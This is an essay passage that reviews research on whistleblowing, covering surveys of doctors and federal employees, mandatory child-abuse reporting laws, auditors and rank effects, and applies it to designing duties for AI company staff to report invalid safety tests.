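Feldman and Lobel's respondents also thought they would report more often than other people would, which can't have been true of all of them. Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran (2005) found a similar problem when they combined 193 correlations from 26 samples covering 18,781 people in *Whistleblowing in organizations*. Personal traits, workplace conditions and the kind of wrongdoing were all better predictors of whether people said they would report than of whether they had reported. A survey in which AI staff promised to obey a new duty would therefore be weak evidence that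 they would obey it.

### More reports, but not always more problems solved

In one laboratory experiment, Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider (2020, *Whistleblower Protection*) found that protecting whistleblowers produced more reports, as expected, but did not improve detection or deter misconduct as their theory predicted. Baseless claims and less informative reports explained only part of the shortfall. A company that judges its reporting system by the number of reports may therefore think the system is working when it isn't catching more problems.

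The punishment that follows a report seems to matter a great deal. *Internal whistleblowing systems without proper sanctions may backfire* (2023) describes a laboratory test of internal reporting channels. When punishment for misconduct was mild and hesitant, almost nobody used the channel, and misconduct was more common than with no channel at all. Severe and certain punishment reversed this, and the channel could then deter misconduct.

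An AI company that finds an honest mistake in a safety test should correct it without punishing anyone. If reports never led to a new test, staff would probably become reluctant to report, much as they would if they were punished.

Willingness to report also depends on who receives the report. In a second experiment with 364 people, Schmolke and Utikal varied whether the player with the power to punish had gained or lost from the misconduct. Among witnesses who had lost, 76 per cent were willing to report to someone who had also lost, but only 41 per cent to someone who had profited. Their reluctance was justified, since recipients who had profited took away fewer than 8 points on average, compared with 73 for those who had lost.

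A manager whose bonus depends on the launch date is in a similar position to the recipient who profited. In the faulty-test case, this is a reason to let the evaluator write to the safety committee directly, and to choose committee members who don't gain from a quick release.

### Doctors who already have a duty

American doctors have long had a professional duty to report colleagues who are unfit to practise, and many states also require it by law. *Physicians' Perceptions, Preparedness for Reporting, and Experiences Related to Impaired and Incompetent Colleagues* (DesRoches et al., 2010) reports a survey about this duty of doctors in several specialties, in which 1,891 of 2,938 eligible doctors responded.

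Only 64 per cent of the doctors surveyed agreed that doctors should report every colleague who is significantly impaired or incompetent. Seventeen per cent (309 doctors) had direct personal knowledge of an incompetent colleague where they worked, and about two-thirds of those had reported one.

There was no comparison group of doctors without a duty to report, so the two-thirds figure does not show how many would have reported anyway. The true figure could also be lower, because the doctors described their own conduct and some who had failed in a professional duty might not have admitted it. Even so, a large minority did not report, despite a long-established duty in a profession that can take away a member's livelihood.

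The doctors' most common reason for doing nothing, given by 19 per cent, was a belief that somebody else was dealing with the problem. Another 15 per cent thought nothing would happen, and 12 per cent feared retribution. A duty that lasts until the committee confirms it has the evaluator's note would address the most common reason, which stronger protection from retaliation would not.

### Civil servants who already have a duty

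American federal employees also have a duty under ethics regulations to "disclose waste, fraud, abuse, and corruption to appropriate authorities". The Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals and studies the civil service, has asked them several times what they did when they saw wrongdoing.

The U.S. Merit Systems Protection Board's *Whistleblowing in the Federal Government* (1993) found that, among federal employees who had seen illegal or wasteful activity in the past year, 30 per cent reported it in 1983 and 50 per cent in 1992. President George H. W. Bush put a duty to report into an executive order in 1989, but Congress strengthened whistleblowers' protection in the same year, and agencies were also encouraging staff to report. Any of these changes might have caused the rise, so it doesn't show what a duty achieves.

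The U.S. Merit Systems Protection Board's *Blowing The Whistle* (2011) reports on a larger survey, conducted in 2010, with more than 40,000 respondents. About 11 per cent had seen wrongdoing, and 35 per cent of those had not reported it to anyone, down from 40 per cent in 1992. Thirty-six per cent had told a co-worker and 33 per cent their immediate supervisor. Only 5 per cent had gone to their agency's inspector general, and fewer than 1 per cent to the news media. Although the duty to report had been in writing for two decades, employees still made most reports to people they worked with, some of whom could do nothing about them.

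As with the doctors, a sense of futility was a bigger obstacle than fear. In 1992, 59 per cent of those who kept quiet thought nothing would be done, and 33 per cent feared reprisals. In 2010, 97 per cent of all respondents said that danger to people's lives would be important to their decision to report. Only 16 per cent said this of a cash award. Perhaps respondents underestimated how much money would influence them, since rewards had a much larger effect in the laboratory.

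The duty did not make reporting safe. In both 1992 and 2010, a little over a third of the employees who thought they had been identified as the source of a report said managers had punished or threatened them for it. Fewer than half of those who reported in 2010 thought they had been identified, so the share of everyone who reported and perceived reprisals was probably much lower. Some may also have blamed a report for a bad appraisal they would have received anyway. In a 2016 survey of about 14,000 federal employees, 14.3 per cent perceived reprisals for whistleblowing in their workplace, up from 8.1 per cent in 2010, according to the Whistleblowers Blog.

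### Do duties produce unfounded reports?

Child protection provides the best evidence on whether duties make people report, because governments have introduced reporting duties on known dates and counted the results. In 2009, Western Australia began to require doctors, nurses, midwives, teachers and police officers to report suspected child sexual abuse. *Impact of a new mandatory reporting law on reporting and identification of child sexual abuse* (Mathews, Lee and Norman, 2016) compares the three years before the change with the four years after it.

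Reports from these professions rose from an average of 662 a year before the law to 2,448 afterwards, and substantiated cases rose from an average of 160 a year to 327. The duty therefore coincided with a doubling in the number of abused children whom officials identified, but the share of reports that investigators substantiated fell from about 24 per cent to 13 per cent. Officials received roughly eleven additional reports for each additional substantiated case.

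The remaining reports were not all false. Officials didn't investigate every report, and real abuse can be hard to prove. In the law's first two years, they investigated a smaller share of reports than before, which suggests the law produced more work than they had expected. They later caught up. An AI company that introduces a duty to report should expect a similar rush of reports, and would be unwise to introduce the duty in the week before a major release.

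Who has the duty may also affect the quality of reports. Some American states require every adult to report suspected child abuse, while others require it only of certain professions. Ho, Gross and Bettencourt (2017) compared them in *Universal Mandatory Reporting Policies and the Odds of Identifying Child Physical Abuse*. States with a universal duty did not confirm more physical abuse, and reports there were less likely to be confirmed. States differ in many other ways, so this doesn't prove that universal duties lower the quality of reports, but it gives some support to asking more of evaluators than of an engineer who happens to hear about a faulty test.

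Reports inside companies seem to be better founded. *Whistle‐blowing to internal auditors* surveyed 129 chief internal auditors at American manufacturers, 71 per cent of whom had received complaints in the previous two years. When investigated, 65 per cent of the complaints proved true. Most of the employees who complained presumably chose to, so a duty to report might lower the percentage of complaints that are true.

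A false alarm about a faulty test also causes much less trouble than one in child protection. A social worker may have to question a frightened family, but a committee member only has to ask which version of the model the team tested. A company could accept ten mistaken reports of that kind to catch one invalid test, but ten vague reports that a model seems dangerous would be harder to accept because each could take weeks to investigate.

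### Higher rank can make people less likely to object

*Hierarchical rank and principled dissent* (Kennedy and Anderson, 2017) gives supporters of graded duties the most reason to worry. In data on more than 11,000 employees, it found that those of higher rank were less likely to object to unethical practices. Two experiments also found that rank itself made the difference, which the employee data alone couldn't show because companies may not promote people who complain.

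Their explanation is that people with higher rank identify more strongly with their group, and so see its practices as more ethical than junior people do. On this account, such an executive stays silent because he has no concern to raise, and fear has little to do with it.

Schmolke and Utikal describe a 2013 study that supports part of this account. In it, Waytz and colleagues found that people prompted to value fairness reported more unethical behaviour than people prompted to value loyalty. An executive who has spent years building a company has many reasons to feel loyal to it.

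Colleagues seem to expect the opposite of what Kennedy and Anderson found. Wellman, Mayer and colleagues (2016) argue that people expect those with formal power to object to unethical practices and those without it to go along, and that these expectations affect how colleagues see someone who objects. If they are right, a junior evaluator who objects is going against her colleagues' expectations in a way that a vice-president who objects is not.

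A clear duty might help the evaluator by changing what people expect of her. This is a guess, because Wellman and colleagues studied expectations about power, not written duties.

However, Schmolke and Utikal describe a laboratory experiment by Stikeleather in which better-paid participants were more likely to report theft. Pay usually rises with rank, so it could offset some of the effect that Kennedy and Anderson found. Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran, reviewing earlier research, also described whistleblowers as more likely than silent witnesses to hold higher-level or supervisory jobs.

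The argument for grading also assumes that senior people risk less by speaking up. In 2010, the U.S. Merit Systems Protection Board found no sign that salary affected how people fared after being identified as the source of a report. The numbers were small, and the Board warned against reading much into them. Still, the finding is one more reason to base executives' heavier duties on their power to act rather than on an assumption that they risk less.

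### People report more when it is their job

Internal auditors are a useful comparison because their employers pay them to find problems. Miceli, Near and Schwenk (1991), in *Who Blows the Whistle and Why?*, surveyed 653 directors of internal auditing who believed they had seen wrongdoing. The directors were less likely to report it if they didn't feel that their morals or their role compelled them to, if they worked for a very bureaucratic organisation, or if they thought their own performance was below average.

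These are fairly senior people, so seniority doesn't always keep people quiet. But feeling obliged differs from having an obligation. Some directors apparently had the same job as the others but did not feel that it required a report, and it is unclear whether a written rule would have changed their minds.

When the directors did report, they were more likely to go to an outside agency if the wrongdoing harmed the public or co-workers, had few other witnesses, or was theft by relatively low-level workers. The finding about theft fits the worry that a graded scheme would punish middle managers and spare executives, because people may find it easier to report someone below them to an outsider.

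*Whistleblowing in public accounting* reports a survey of 122 auditors in charge of audits. They were more willing to report a breach of auditing standards than a breach of their professional code, and less willing to report if others would learn their names. Their willingness did not differ significantly between an anonymous channel and one where the recipient knew their names but kept them confidential. The evaluator in the faulty-test case can't be anonymous because so few people have read the log, but confidentiality might reassure her nearly as much, though in a small team her colleagues may still guess who reported.

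A duty to find problems doesn't guarantee that someone will find them. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. It credited employees with about 17 per cent of detections, compared with 10 per cent for auditors and 7 per cent for the SEC. Employees had no general duty to look for fraud, but they had access to information that outside auditors and regulators lacked.

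Money also made a difference. In healthcare, where people who expose fraud against the government can often claim a share of the money it recovers, employees revealed 41 per cent of the frauds, compared with 14 per cent in other industries. Healthcare differs from other industries in more than its rewards, but the gap is hard to reconcile with the view of the federal employees who thought a cash award wouldn't influence them.

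The study covers only frauds that became public, so an executive who discovered a false account and quietly corrected it wouldn't be counted. The figures show who exposes wrongdoing that a company's management has failed to deal with, not who reports problems in general.

### How the findings could fit together

The simplest way to reconcile these results is to separate rank from role. A promotion makes someone more attached to the company, while a role such as internal auditor gives her a reason to look for its faults. A head of safety testing has both high rank and such a role. Kennedy and Anderson's work suggests that her rank would make her slower to object, and Miceli and colleagues' work suggests that a sense of duty would make her quicker, but neither shows which effect would be stronger.

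The studies also begin at different points. Miceli and colleagues surveyed people who already believed they had seen wrongdoing, as did the Merit Systems Protection Board when it asked who had reported. If Kennedy and Anderson are right that senior people often don't see anything wrong in the first place, those surveys would leave many of them out. Executives could therefore notice fewer problems and still readily report the ones they do notice.

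This affects how an AI company should write the duty. If the chief executive must act whenever he believes a release is unsafe, he could sincerely do nothing, because he is the person most likely to believe it is safe. A duty to act whenever a critical test proves invalid depends much less on his opinion of the company, because the logs show whether the team used the right settings.

Kennedy and Anderson's results could support opposite conclusions about rank. One is that executives need a legal duty because they won't object on their own. The other is that such a duty will achieve less than hoped, so the company should rely on evaluators and outsiders. The first seems right about responsibility, since executives can stop a release and shouldn't escape blame because promotion has made them complacent. The second is the safer basis for designing a reporting system, which shouldn't depend on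 an executive noticing the problem.

The evidence for scaling duties by role is somewhat better. Companies can assign someone to check each critical test, require her to sign for the result, and tell everyone else that her job includes asking awkward questions. That should make her feel obliged to report a fault and make her colleagues less surprised when she does. She still needs enough access to see the faults she is expected to report.

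### What is known about AI staff

Figures on AI companies are scarce. The insiders AIWI interviewed were often unfamiliar with their company's reporting system and distrusted it. One insider quoted in AIWI's *Call on AI Companies* felt uncomfortable even asking how the system worked. Another expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination".

Both remarks suggest problems that a duty alone wouldn't solve. An employee who asks how to report a concern may reveal that she has one, so a company should explain its system to everyone before they need it. This might also improve trust. In the U.S. Merit Systems Protection Board's 2010 survey of federal staff, 74 per cent of those who said their agency had taught them their rights thought the protections against reprisal were adequate, compared with 14 per cent of those who said it hadn't. The gap is large, though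 people who already trusted their agency may have remembered the training more favourably.

Subtle retaliation is harder to deal with. If a manager stops inviting the evaluator to meetings, she may never be able to prove why, and training won't change that.

There is more evidence that AI staff are worried than that they report their worries. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought, Report Says* (Perrigo, 2024) covered a US government-commissioned study whose co-author said the level of concern was "difficult to overstate". In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers by the research group AI Impacts, the typical respondent gave a 5 per cent chance of AI causing human extinction or something similarly severe. Neither finding shows what these people did when they saw a specific problem at work.

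The only direct claim about rank is Samuel Marks's remark that more senior employees are more concerned. Marks leads a team at Anthropic that studies how to oversee models, but Nolan reports that he was speaking for himself, and he gave no figures. He may know the views of senior staff better than those of junior staff. Senior people also risk less by voicing concern, so they may only sound more worried.

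Even if Marks is right, his remark is consistent with Kennedy and Anderson's finding that senior people judged their own group's practices more kindly. Someone can believe that AI might kill everyone and that her company is the best one to build it. Jacob Coxon described much the same attitude at Anthropic when he resigned. An executive who thinks this way might worry a great deal about AI and very little about one test at her own company.

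So Marks's remark supports giving senior people a duty to say what they think of the overall danger, because they seem to have views about it. It is weak evidence that they would report a faulty test.

### How far the results carry over to AI

The finding most likely to apply to AI companies is that people stay silent when they expect reporting to change nothing. It appears among both doctors and civil servants, and people whose warnings were set aside by OpenAI's executives would have learned to expect the same. People also tend to report internally first. According to AIWI, about three-quarters of recipients of SEC whistleblower awards had done so, and it expects AI staff to do the same.

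The size of the duty's effect is much less certain. The 22-point increase in the laboratory came from people who faced no angry colleagues and had no doubt about what they had seen. The evaluator has seen a clear mistake but doesn't know whether it hides a danger. A duty to report mistakes might affect her roughly as it affected people in the game, but she would be unsure whether a duty to report dangers applied.

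Many AI researchers could find another job within weeks, which ought to make them more willing to report concerns than a civil servant whose pension depends on staying. But others have shares they can't yet sell, or a visa that depends on their employer.

The effect of rank could be stronger in AI than elsewhere. People who join a company because they think it is safer than its rivals may identify with it more than employees of a car parts manufacturer identify with theirs. If identification stops senior people from seeing problems, companies that pride themselves on safety need to be especially careful about relying on their leaders' judgement. Nobody has tested this at an AI developer, and the same pride might instead make leaders quicker to correct a mistake.

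### What AI developers could measure

Companies already have some of the data needed to check these guesses. When a test turns out to be faulty, a company could use access records to count how many people opened the relevant log before anyone reported the fault. It could then compare evaluators with engineers, and managers with their staff, instead of counting only those who came forward. It would have to promise not to use the results to punish people, or staff would stop opening logs.

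Anthropic could compare reports from before and after February 2026, when its policy began requiring managers to escalate them immediately. If reports reached the Responsible Scaling Officer faster, and he confirmed as many of the problems as before, that would suggest the duty helped. If the number of reports rose but the number of confirmed problems didn't, the duty may only have made managers more cautious. Staff may also have reported more because of the public alarm about AI safety during the year, which would complicate the comparison.

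An experiment would be more convincing. A developer could randomly assign some teams a duty to report faulty tests and others only protection for reporting them. It could then plant harmless errors in practice tests and see which teams reported them, and how quickly. Airports similarly insert images of fake weapons into luggage scans to check whether screeners notice. Staff would need to know that such drills take place, and the developer could never plant errors in a test that a real release depended on.

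A single company probably has too few teams to detect anything but a large difference, so several developers would need to run the same experiment and share the results. The experiment should also include executives. A company could send its senior leaders a summary with an obvious gap, and give half of them a form requiring them to confirm how the team ran the test. If many more of the leaders with the form asked about the gap, that would suggest a specific duty can overcome some of the effect of rank on people's judgement. If hardly anyone asked, with or without the form, the company would have good reason to send evaluators' reports to someone outside its leadership.
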